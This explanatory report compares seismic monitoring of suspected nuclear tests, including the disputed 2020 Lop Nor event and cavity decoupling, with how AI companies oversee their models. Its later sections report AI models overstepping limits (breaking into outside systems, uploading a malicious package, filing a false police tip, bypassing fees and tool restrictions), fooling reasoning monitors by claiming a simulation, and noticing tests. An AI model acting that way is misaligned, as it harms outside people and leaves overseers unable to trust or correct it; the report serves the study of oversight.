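Between 13 and 23 May 2010, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia made unusual detections of radioactive xenon and its decay products in air that had passed over North Korea a few days earlier. In *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (2012), the Swedish radionuclide expert Lars-Erik De Geer argued that a small nuclear test on about 11 May, with an estimated yield of 50 to 200 tonnes, could explain them. He at first proposed another test in April to account for the mixture of xenon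 isotopes, but dropped that idea in a later paper.

No seismic network had reported an explosion, so David Schaff, Kim and Richards searched the recordings from a sensitive station in north-eastern China for the five days that mattered in De Geer's scenarios. They used signals from known North Korean tests as templates. They found nothing, and concluded in 2012 that no explosion above about one tonne could have taken place near the test site on those days unless somebody had muffled it.

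The two findings are hard to reconcile. The best muffling on record reduced an explosion's apparent yield by a factor of 70, so in theory an explosion of up to 70 tonnes could have looked like a one-tonne explosion. That limit is within the bottom of De Geer's range. Factors of 20 to 40 are more realistic in hard rock, and they lower the limit to 20 to 40 tonnes, which is below his range. The explosion could also have been somewhere else in North Korea.

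In 2015, Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported a tiny seismic event near North Korea's test site on 12 May 2010. They identified it as a nuclear test with a yield of about three tonnes, which seemed to make the seismic and radionuclide evidence agree. Kim, Richards and colleagues re-examined the event with data from more stations in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* (2017), and found that the balance of P and S waves looked like that of an earthquake.

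That result weakened the seismic case for a test but did not explain the xenon, whose origin remains unsettled. The radionuclide evidence suggests that nuclear fission took place but does not show exactly where. The seismic evidence gives the place and time of an event, but that event was probably not an explosion.

### The accusation about 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used *decoupling*, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations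 as a signatory of the treaty, and that in 2019 it had only expressed concerns.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details of the alleged Chinese nuclear test. He said a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nor, had recorded a signal of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 UTC, and that there was very little chance it was anything but "a singular explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). When NPR asked whether the United States had more evidence than the public seismic readings, Yeaw declined to answer.

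China called the accusation completely groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Both governments therefore had a reason to favour their own version of what happened in 2020, whether or not it was true.

The signal was very weak for a nuclear test. Ten documented tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Even the smallest would have produced waves about 140 times as strong. The station in Kazakhstan belongs to the treaty's network, so experts in many countries could examine the same recording.

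### What the CTBTO said

On 6 February, Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, responded to the accusation by saying that the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February, he said that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. He said they were far too small for anyone to assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

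Floyd's description of what the network can do also changed. In October 2025, Floyd said in a CTBTO (2025) statement that it "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". By April 2026, Floyd was acknowledging that the organisation was "way less confident" about explosions below 500 tonnes, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

| Date | What the network can do | What happened on 22 June 2020 |
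| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 October 2025 | Detect any nuclear test | — |
| 6 February 2026 | Detect tests of about 500 tonnes or more | No event consistent with a test |
| 17 February 2026 | Identify tests of about 500 tonnes or more | Two very small events, cause unknown |
| April 2026 | Much less confidence below 500 tonnes | — |

The two February statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the network can detect an event without recording evidence of a test. But if the data were too poor to show the cause, they could not rule out an explosion either. Readers of the 6 February statement would probably have thought that the CTBTO had ruled one out.

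Osugi finds it unclear why the account changed, but suggests that the CTBTO may have been in contact with the United States. Another possible reason is that Yeaw made the exact time public on 17 February, since a weak signal is much easier to find in a few seconds of data than in a whole day.

The IDC's points system helps explain why its official list had no event at 09:18. P and S waves at a single array would score about 2.5 points, well short of the 3.55 needed even for an automatic event. The IDC could therefore have left these events out without making a mistake.

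The change from "detect" to "identify" also matters. By the National Research Council's formulas, a 500-tonne explosion has a magnitude of about 4.2 in Kazakhstan and 3.8 in Nevada. The IDC's bletin for the wider region around Lop Nor is complete down to a magnitude of about 4.0, according to Kitov, and below that it misses many events. So 500 tonnes is roughly the size above which the network is reliable, not the smallest explosion it could detect. At known test sites, where recordings of past explosions can serve as templates, the detection limit is a few tonnes or less, according to a 2020 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report cited by Liang.

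### What one station can show

NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, found the signal independently and published its assessment on 19 February. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, which fits an explosion. But NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation, because natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them.

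The number of stations matters because a slipping fault sends out strong S waves in some directions and weak ones in others. A station in a weak direction will record something like an explosion, and without a station elsewhere there is no way to tell that it was an earthquake. Ogden, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets*, point out that shallow earthquakes in which one block of rock rides up over another can also look very much like explosions. They give Lop Nor as an example of a place where the usual tests have not worked well.

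A larger event in the same area was much easier to judge. On 27 February 2022, seismologists recorded a magnitude 4.8 event near the test site, with waves about 110 times as strong as those from a magnitude 2.75 event. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared recordings from across central Asia and found that they resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests.

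The location is uncertain as well. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events more than 100 kilometres from the test site, according to Osugi, and about 59 kilometres from each other. At a distance of 720 kilometres, an error of one degree in the measured direction of the waves moves the estimated source by about 13 kilometres, and five degrees moves it by about 63. Both events could therefore have come from the same place, and their estimated distance from the test site neither clears China nor supports the accusation. NORSAR said that nobody could fix the location precisely from these data.

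The second signal is also disputed. Rombach interprets it as the collapse of the cavity after a muffled explosion, and thinks the pair resembles neither natural earthquakes nor typical mine blasts. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) lists both cavity collapse and earthquakes as possible causes of such closely spaced shocks. If the CTBTO's two locations were accurate, the collapse theory would be wrong, because they are 59 kilometres apart and the cavity would collapse at the site of the explosion. A collapse would also be slightly surprising after a well-muffled explosion, because muffling works best when the cavity's walls hold.

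Rombach places the event directly beneath the test site and says that national monitoring stations recorded it too. If those recordings exist and are clear enough, they could narrow down the location and the cause. Publishing them would do more to settle the question than further study of the signal from Kazakhstan.

### How much a cavity can hide

An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes its surroundings and sends out strong waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas expands first and presses on a much larger surface. If the pressure is low enough, the walls spring back instead of breaking, and the waves are much weaker. The *decoupling factor* is how many times smaller this makes the explosion's apparent yield.

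The record decoupling factor of 70 comes from a salt dome, and the range of 20 to 40 for hard rock comes from the National Research Council's 2012 study, as Liang reports. A sphere is the best cavity shape, but Kitov notes that chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities have achieved factors of about 5 to 10.

To estimate the true yield of a muffled explosion, seismologists multiply its apparent yield by this factor. NORSAR put the apparent yield of the 2020 event at 3 to 15 tonnes, if it was an explosion, and the US State Department put it at 10. The National Research Council's formulas give about 5 tonnes with the Kazakh values and 18 with those for Nevada, though they come mainly from much larger explosions. The possible true yields are:

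| Type of cavity | Factor | If it looked like 3 tonnes | If it looked like 10 tonnes | If it looked like 15 tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Tunnel | 5–10 | 15–30 | 50–100 | 75–150 |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 60–120 | 200–400 | 300–600 |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 210 | 700 | 1,050 |

The same signal could therefore come from an explosion of three tonnes or of more than a thousand. The difference matters for weapons development. According to Liang's summary of the 2012 study, tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help develop better warhead designs.

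Rombach uses the middle of this table to argue that a nuclear explosion probably took place. A yield of 200 to 400 tonnes would be far too large for the chemical explosions that weapons laboratories use in permitted experiments. But the estimate is that high only because Rombach assumes the event was a muffled explosion, so it cannot be evidence for the accusation. Without that assumption, the signal fits a chemical explosion of about ten tonnes or a small earthquake. Rombach does describe the evidence overall as inconclusive.

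Sources also disagree about the geology at Lop Nor. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site suitable for decoupling because it is in a salt lake. Liang writes that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock. A decoupling factor of 70 would require a thick body of salt deep underground, which a salt lake on the surface does not necessarily indicate, so 20 to 40 seems the safer assumption.

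Muffling has practical limits. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius. If the required volume is proportional to the yield, a 400-tonne explosion would need a radius of about 15 metres, so someone would have to remove some 13,000 cubic metres of rock without attracting attention. Radioactive gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock, even if the seismic signal is tiny. As of March 2026, nobody had announced finding any from the June 2020 event.

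The 500-tonne level assumes an unmuffled explosion. With a decoupling factor of 20 to 40, a muffled explosion would need a yield of 10 to 20 kilotons to produce an equally strong signal. By the same scaling, it would need a cavity 43 to 54 metres in radius. Large muffled tests are therefore much less plausible than muffled tests of a few hundred tonnes, whose signals would be well below the level at which the CTBTO expects to identify a test.

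The United States is trying to improve its ability to recognise such tests. On 30 September 2026, it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site, using radioactive tracers that can show how gas moves through the ground. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026) reports that the data will help check scientific models and refine detection algorithms for decoupled explosions. Such experiments can show what a muffled explosion in Nevada looks like, but they are less informative about Lop Nor, where the rock and the paths of the seismic waves are different.

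### The search for other evidence

Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nor from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant changes. They don't treat this as evidence against a test, because China could have used another part of the large site, and a well-contained explosion in a tunnel might leave nothing visible on the surface. Later images show new construction and tunnelling at the site, but similar work has taken place at the American and Russian test sites.

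They also searched public earthquake catalogues and found only one candidate that day, a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres from the site. It occurred at 18:38 local time (10:38 UTC), 80 minutes after the disputed signal. This was evidently the event Kitov found in the IDC's official bulletin, where it has a magnitude of 3.87 and is the only event listed for the area from 21 to 23 June. Kitov considers it too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test.

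Kitov also reprocessed the three days of data with waveform matching. The search covered a region of about 7 by 9 degrees around Lop Nor and used 76 past events as templates. It found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which is mostly afternoon and evening in western China, and Kitov suspects that most were blasts at mines or other industrial activity.

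This search shows how much activity falls below the official bulletin's threshold, but it does not settle the dispute. No analyst has reviewed the 30 events, and Kitov does not say whether any of them happened at 09:18. The templates were also about 1.5 degrees apart, so a test in a new part of the site might not have matched any of them well. An event recorded by only one station might also have been left out, because the method requires enough evidence from stations that usually detect events in that area.

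The most recent of these assessments, Rombach's from August 2026, still rests on the signal from Kazakhstan and the satellite images. Rombach argues that China's failure to offer a convincing explanation strengthens the suspicion, but that is weak evidence at best. A government that had done nothing on 22 June 2020 might have no explanation for a tiny tremor, and it would have reasons to refuse access if it had other secrets at the site.

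### Detection, identification and agreement

Disputes can arise because the network did not notice an event, because nobody can tell what the event was, or because governments do not accept what the evidence shows. The four cases differ in where the difficulty lay:

| Case | Did seismologists detect an event? | Did they identify it? | Did governments agree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea's six declared tests | Yes | Yes, as explosions | Yes |
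| Kara Sea, 1997 | Yes | Probably an earthquake | Yes, within three months |
| North Korea, May 2010 | Only in a later search | Probably an earthquake, which leaves the xenon unexplained | No formal accusation |
| Lop Nor, June 2020 | Yes, but too weakly for the official list | No | No |

Better detection would not necessarily reduce the number of disputes. The National Research Council's figures imply that about 370 events a day exceed magnitude 2.75 worldwide. If the network could detect all of them but still identify only the larger ones, it would leave hundreds unexplained every day. Any government looking for a reason to accuse another could cite one of these events, and some would happen to be near a test site.

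Nearby stations can improve identification, since recordings from several sides would show whether the waves were as even in all directions as those of an explosion. An on-site inspection could provide even stronger evidence, but it would have been difficult in this case. The CTBTO's two locations are 59 kilometres apart, and an inspection area can be no more than 50 kilometres across, so it could not have included both. Inspectors might have had to choose one without knowing whether the true source was nearby.

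Inspectors would also have had to go soon after the event. Argon-37, a radioactive gas they would look for, loses half its activity every 35 days. By the time DiNanno made the accusation, 2,055 days (about 59 half-lives) had passed, and practically none would have been left. Inspectors arriving in 2026 could still have looked for a cavity or drilled for longer-lived debris, but only if they knew where to drill. The treaty would have allowed the United States to request an inspection in 2020 using its own data, even though the event was not in the IDC's bulletin. It is unclear whether American analysts suspected a test at that time.

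Even proof of an explosion might not have produced agreement, because there is some dispute about what the treaty prohibits. Liang writes that the negotiators all understood it to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Rodgers and Bermudez say that the treaty contains no agreed definition and that the line is technically difficult to draw. Experiments that stay below it can release almost no nuclear energy. Rombach puts the amount in American experiments at the equivalent of about 0.1 milligrams of TNT. An experiment just above the line could still release much less nuclear energy than the chemical explosives that set it off, and a distant seismometer could not distinguish it from one below the line.

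## How does AI oversight combine automated flags with human review?

AI companies use software, usually another AI model, to check millions of records of their systems' activity, and people review a tiny share of the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have published how many records some of their monitors checked and, in some cases, how many they flagged. They have published much less about false alarms and misses, so outsiders cannot calculate error rates like those for the International Data Centre (IDC).

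### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI's staff use AI agents to write and run code, and a monitor checks the session records for signs of *misalignment*, when an agent acts against its users' or developers' intentions. Each alert has a severity level. According to SecurityBrief, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate alert. None triggered a top-level alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, the sustained pursuit of a hidden goal.

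Staff from OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams review the moderate alerts. They had about seven a day to review, while IDC analysts had to check 149 events a day in 2013. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from colleagues who were deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, so real problems were even rarer. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many alerts were false alarms.

The only evidence about missed problems is that the monitor flagged every session employees had separately reported, as well as some they had not. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, a monitor that misses a fifth of all problems would still have an 11 percent chance of catching all ten. Employees also probably report the most obvious problems, which a monitor should find easily.

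The lack of top-level alerts is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the monitor catches every case that warrants one, finding none in 20 million sessions suggests that such cases occur in fewer than about 1 in 7 million sessions. If it catches only a tenth of them, the limit is about 1 in 700,000.

The monitor checks sessions after they have happened. SecurityBrief notes that a faster version could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

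### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

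Anthropic had found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, complete records of what a model wrote and did. To publish quickly, it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation investigating the incidents. It contained a fourth break-in, which had gone unnoticed since January.

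Anthropic then searched far more widely, in two stages:

| Step | Transcripts | Who or what did the checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage | 481 million | A scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses |
| Second stage | 9.2 million | Claude |
| Serious incidents found | 4, in 7 test runs | — |

The first stage passed on 1.9 percent of the transcripts, which was still too many for people to read. A hundred people reading 100 a day each would have needed about four years. Anthropic's summary of the search does not give the number of transcripts that people then read.

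The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding those four is a fairly weak test of the method, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Serious runs made up about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts searched, while nuclear tests made up about 1 in 210,000 of the events on the IDC's automatic list. The comparison is loose because Anthropic deliberately included many transcripts that were unlikely to contain a break-in.

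Anthropic also tried several of its monitors on the original three incidents, and its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a live classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. Human review therefore happens after the software has intervened, so a false alarm interrupts a task as well as taking up a reviewer's time. Anthropic does not appear to have published how often false alarms occur.

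The monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards did worse. They caught two of the three incidents but missed the most serious one, which involved Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor judged its actions harmless for that reason. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when it relied on the models' written reasoning to explain the incidents. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Human reviewers can be misled by the same text, so they need to look at what the model did as well as how it explained itself.

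### The false tip to the police

Less serious cases took longer to get attention. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
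- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

In one example, Claude Mythos 5 avoided a state agency's fee for database access by using a token it had found in the agency's public dashboard. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, and says the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

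The best-documented case is a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, a test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It added that it recalled someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description of the killer.

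| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The date of discovery comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates the notification to 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report dates it to 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

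Much of the delay came from the order in which Anthropic searched. According to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests. It then widened the review to other tests with internet access, but at first looked only for incidents as bad as the break-ins. It turned to milder cases after finding no more of those.

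Reviewing the worst cases first is sensible when reviewers are scarce, but a milder case can then wait for months. IDC analysts instead review every event on the automatic list, large or small, and aim to publish within ten days. An AI company could set a similar deadline for every flag, though it would need enough staff to handle the minor ones. This suggestion is an inference from the two systems, and neither Anthropic nor the IDC has proposed it.

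The test's instructions may also have made the tip harder to notice. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. A monitor that checked only for violations of the instructions could have judged the tip acceptable.

The police also had an automated filter, which marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The filter kept a false lead out of the investigation, but it also meant that no detective saw the message and wondered where it came from. The police learned of it only from Anthropic.

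Rijo points out that Anthropic's report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs with such behaviour. Readers therefore cannot tell how common cases like the false tip were. Anthropic is still searching a much larger set of transcripts and plans to report further cases.

It has switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its new tools blocked every case in the report. That check was necessary, but it covered only cases that somebody had already found. The IDC has the same difficulty when it adjusts its software using misses that its analysts noticed.

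### How false alarms determine the workload

AI companies have not published enough to show how many reviewers their monitors would keep busy, but an invented example makes the problem clear. Suppose a company has ten million sessions a day, ten of which involve serious misconduct. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the serious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others:

True flags = 10 × 0.9 = 9

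False flags = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

About one flag in 1,100 is a serious case. If each person can review 100 flags in an eight-hour day, they have less than five minutes for each flag and will see a serious case about once every 11 days. At that rate, the company needs 100 reviewers.

The IDC's automatic list has about 150 events a day, so reviewers with 10,000 flags a day would face nearly 70 times as many cases. The IDC analysts' first pass takes very roughly half an hour per event. At that pace, reviewing all the flags would take about 600 people.

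The workload depends almost entirely on the rate of false flags:

| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | Flags per day | Reviewers needed | Share of flags that are serious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100,009 | 1,000 | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 10,009 | 100 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1,009 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 109 | 1 | 8% |

To match the seismic workload of 150 cases a day, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 71,000.

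A second monitor can help by filtering the flags. Suppose it removes 99 percent of the false flags among the 10,009 and keeps 90 percent of the true ones. That would leave about 108 flags, eight of them serious, and one person could review nearly all of them. The company would miss about two serious sessions a day instead of one. The calculation assumes that the second monitor is just as accurate on cases that people or software got wrong before. If a model's misleading explanation gets past one monitor, it may well get past another that reads the same text.

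It would also be very hard for reviewers to measure how many serious cases the monitor misses. In the original example, the nearly ten million sessions that the monitor does not flag each day include one serious case. If reviewers read 100 of those sessions at random every day, they would find a missed case about once every 270 years. A better method would be to plant known examples of misconduct and count how many the monitor catches, although planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

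A flag can be correct even when the behaviour it catches is minor. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is the report Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's completions, or single responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002 percent. For every ten million completions, that means up to 1,000 attempts to get around restrictions and up to 20 cases of clear dishonesty. Reviewers could therefore spend much of their time on correct but minor flags. The reported rates leave out whatever the monitoring missed.

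### When people cannot keep up

AI can find more software flaws than people can check. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches for flaws itself and reports them to *maintainers*, the people, often volunteers, who look after open-source programs.

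In the six months to October, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people reviewed only about 6,000. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate the findings. The IDC's analysts checked all of their 149 events a day. Anthropic's models proposed a similar number of flaws, about 160 a day, but its reviewers checked only about 33. At that rate, the remaining 23,000 would take nearly two years to review, even if the models found nothing new.

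A second queue forms after the review, because maintainers have to examine each report and write a fix. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports, and the security company VulnCheck has followed it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives the figures for early September. Those for 2 November come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and from Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*:

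| | Early September | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In those two months, the number of reported flaws waiting for a fix rose by 2,770, while the number marked fixed rose by only 15. Duplicates also grew to 23 percent of the ledger. Most duplicates are probably real flaws, but someone has to read each report to find out that it repeats an earlier one.

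The ledger may make the backlog look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, finds VulnCheck's criticism only partly justified. The ledger covers Anthropic's reports to open-source projects, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck also counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed, which suggests the ledger may lag behind some fixes.

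The dispute about accuracy resembles the one over false events on the IDC's automatic list. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of findings are real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. Both figures could be right, because a report can describe a real programming error that maintainers do not consider a security risk, much as a real earthquake can fall short of the standard for the official bulletin. The curl reports also came from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's new service for projects that sign up. VulnCheck says this service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, which moves work from Anthropic's queue to theirs.

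Better detection has made the shortage of reviewers worse. On CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, the best AI models' scores rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. Maintainers could once dismiss many AI-written reports as nonsense, but now more of them are good, and good reports take longer to deal with.

### Can AI models take over the judging?

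AI models could do more of the reviewing, as Claude did in the second stage of Anthropic's search. This seems reasonable for a narrow question, such as whether a model broke into a real website, but it is less promising where the right answer depends on expert judgment.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested one such judgment. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. They kept only the judgments that the researchers said they were strongly confident in, which left 92 pairs of proposals. AI models then had to pick the proposal in each pair that the experts preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60 percent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced human researcher would agree on 77 percent.

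Guessing would score 50 percent on average, but with only 92 pairs, it would score about 60 percent or more roughly 4 percent of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model could do the task at all, especially since this model was the best of several.

The human figure is also a limit. Even on pairs chosen because experts felt sure, a researcher would disagree with the benchmark's answer almost a quarter of the time. Experts would probably disagree more often on less clear-cut pairs. Seismologists can sometimes settle a disagreement with recordings from another network, but no such independent record shows which research proposal is better. Someone could carry out both projects and compare the results, but that would take far longer than reviewing the proposals.

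TASTE is about choosing research rather than spotting misconduct, so its percentages do not apply directly to monitors. It matters for oversight because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. Its results suggest that a person should still decide whether an AI system's proposed safety project is worthwhile.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing and education. The people in charge must be able to:

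- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore or overrule the output
- stop the system

Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. That would not always be long enough, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its January 2026 break-in.

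The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control. Article 14 sets no other numbers, such as what share of cases people must review, how quickly they must do so or how many cases one person may handle in a day. A company with 100 reviewers and 10,000 flags a day would have to decide whether five minutes per flag is effective oversight.

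These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 14 will not cover most of the monitoring described here, because an agent that writes code inside an AI company does not normally count as high-risk. Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities, but it does not require them to have a person review each flag.

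## Where does the comparison with AI oversight fail?

The comparison is weakest because an AI system may notice a test and behave differently during it, and because AI companies hold most of the records that outsiders would need to check their work. AI behaviour also lacks a fixed physical signature, changes with each new model and can do harm within seconds. The history of seismic monitoring suggests partial answers to most of these problems, though these are inferences that seismologists have not themselves proposed.

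### No fixed signature

Every underground explosion pushes rock outwards, so past Soviet explosions are some guide to a North Korean one. Harmful AI behaviour has no common form, because whether an action is harmful depends on what the system had permission to do. An agent that fills in a web form may be doing its job or sending the police a false tip, and the recorded clicks can look much the same.

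An analyst cannot reliably settle a case from the reasons a model gives for its actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

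In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

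Seismic measurements don't always settle what caused an event. Four of North Korea's six tests fell on or above the old line between explosions and earthquakes, and the cause of the June 2020 event near Lop Nor is still in dispute. The International Data Centre (IDC) handles this by establishing what happened, where and when, and leaving others to judge the cause. An AI company could likewise start by determining which systems an agent contacted and what it changed. But it would also need a rule about what the agent was allowed to do, which it can't get from measurements.

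### Often no later answer

Seismologists can check the IDC's lists against local networks' records of the same earthquakes. An AI agent's actions leave a similar outside record only if they reach someone else's system. The Philadelphia police, for example, had their own copy of the false tip. If an agent quietly weakened a safety experiment inside a company, there might be no outside record.

A second investigation of the same records helps less than a second monitoring network would. Anthropic and the institute published their accounts of the July incident on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models could have improved because they were trained better or because they recognized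 that they were being tested.

Two seismologists reading the same station's recording can disagree in the same way, and a recording from a station in another direction may resolve the disagreement. The nearest equivalent for AI is to repeat the situation and change one thing at a time, as the institute did in its simulations. However, a model that detects signs of a simulation may not behave as it would in real use.

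### Models that notice the test

AI models increasingly consider whether they are being tested, whereas rock does not respond to seismometers. UK AISI reported this behavior in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96 percent of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

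That figure does not show how often the model changed its behaviour. An employee may wonder whether a suspicious email is a company drill and still handle it correctly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more relevant measure from Anthropic. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, investigators linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness improved or worsened behaviour, or by how much.

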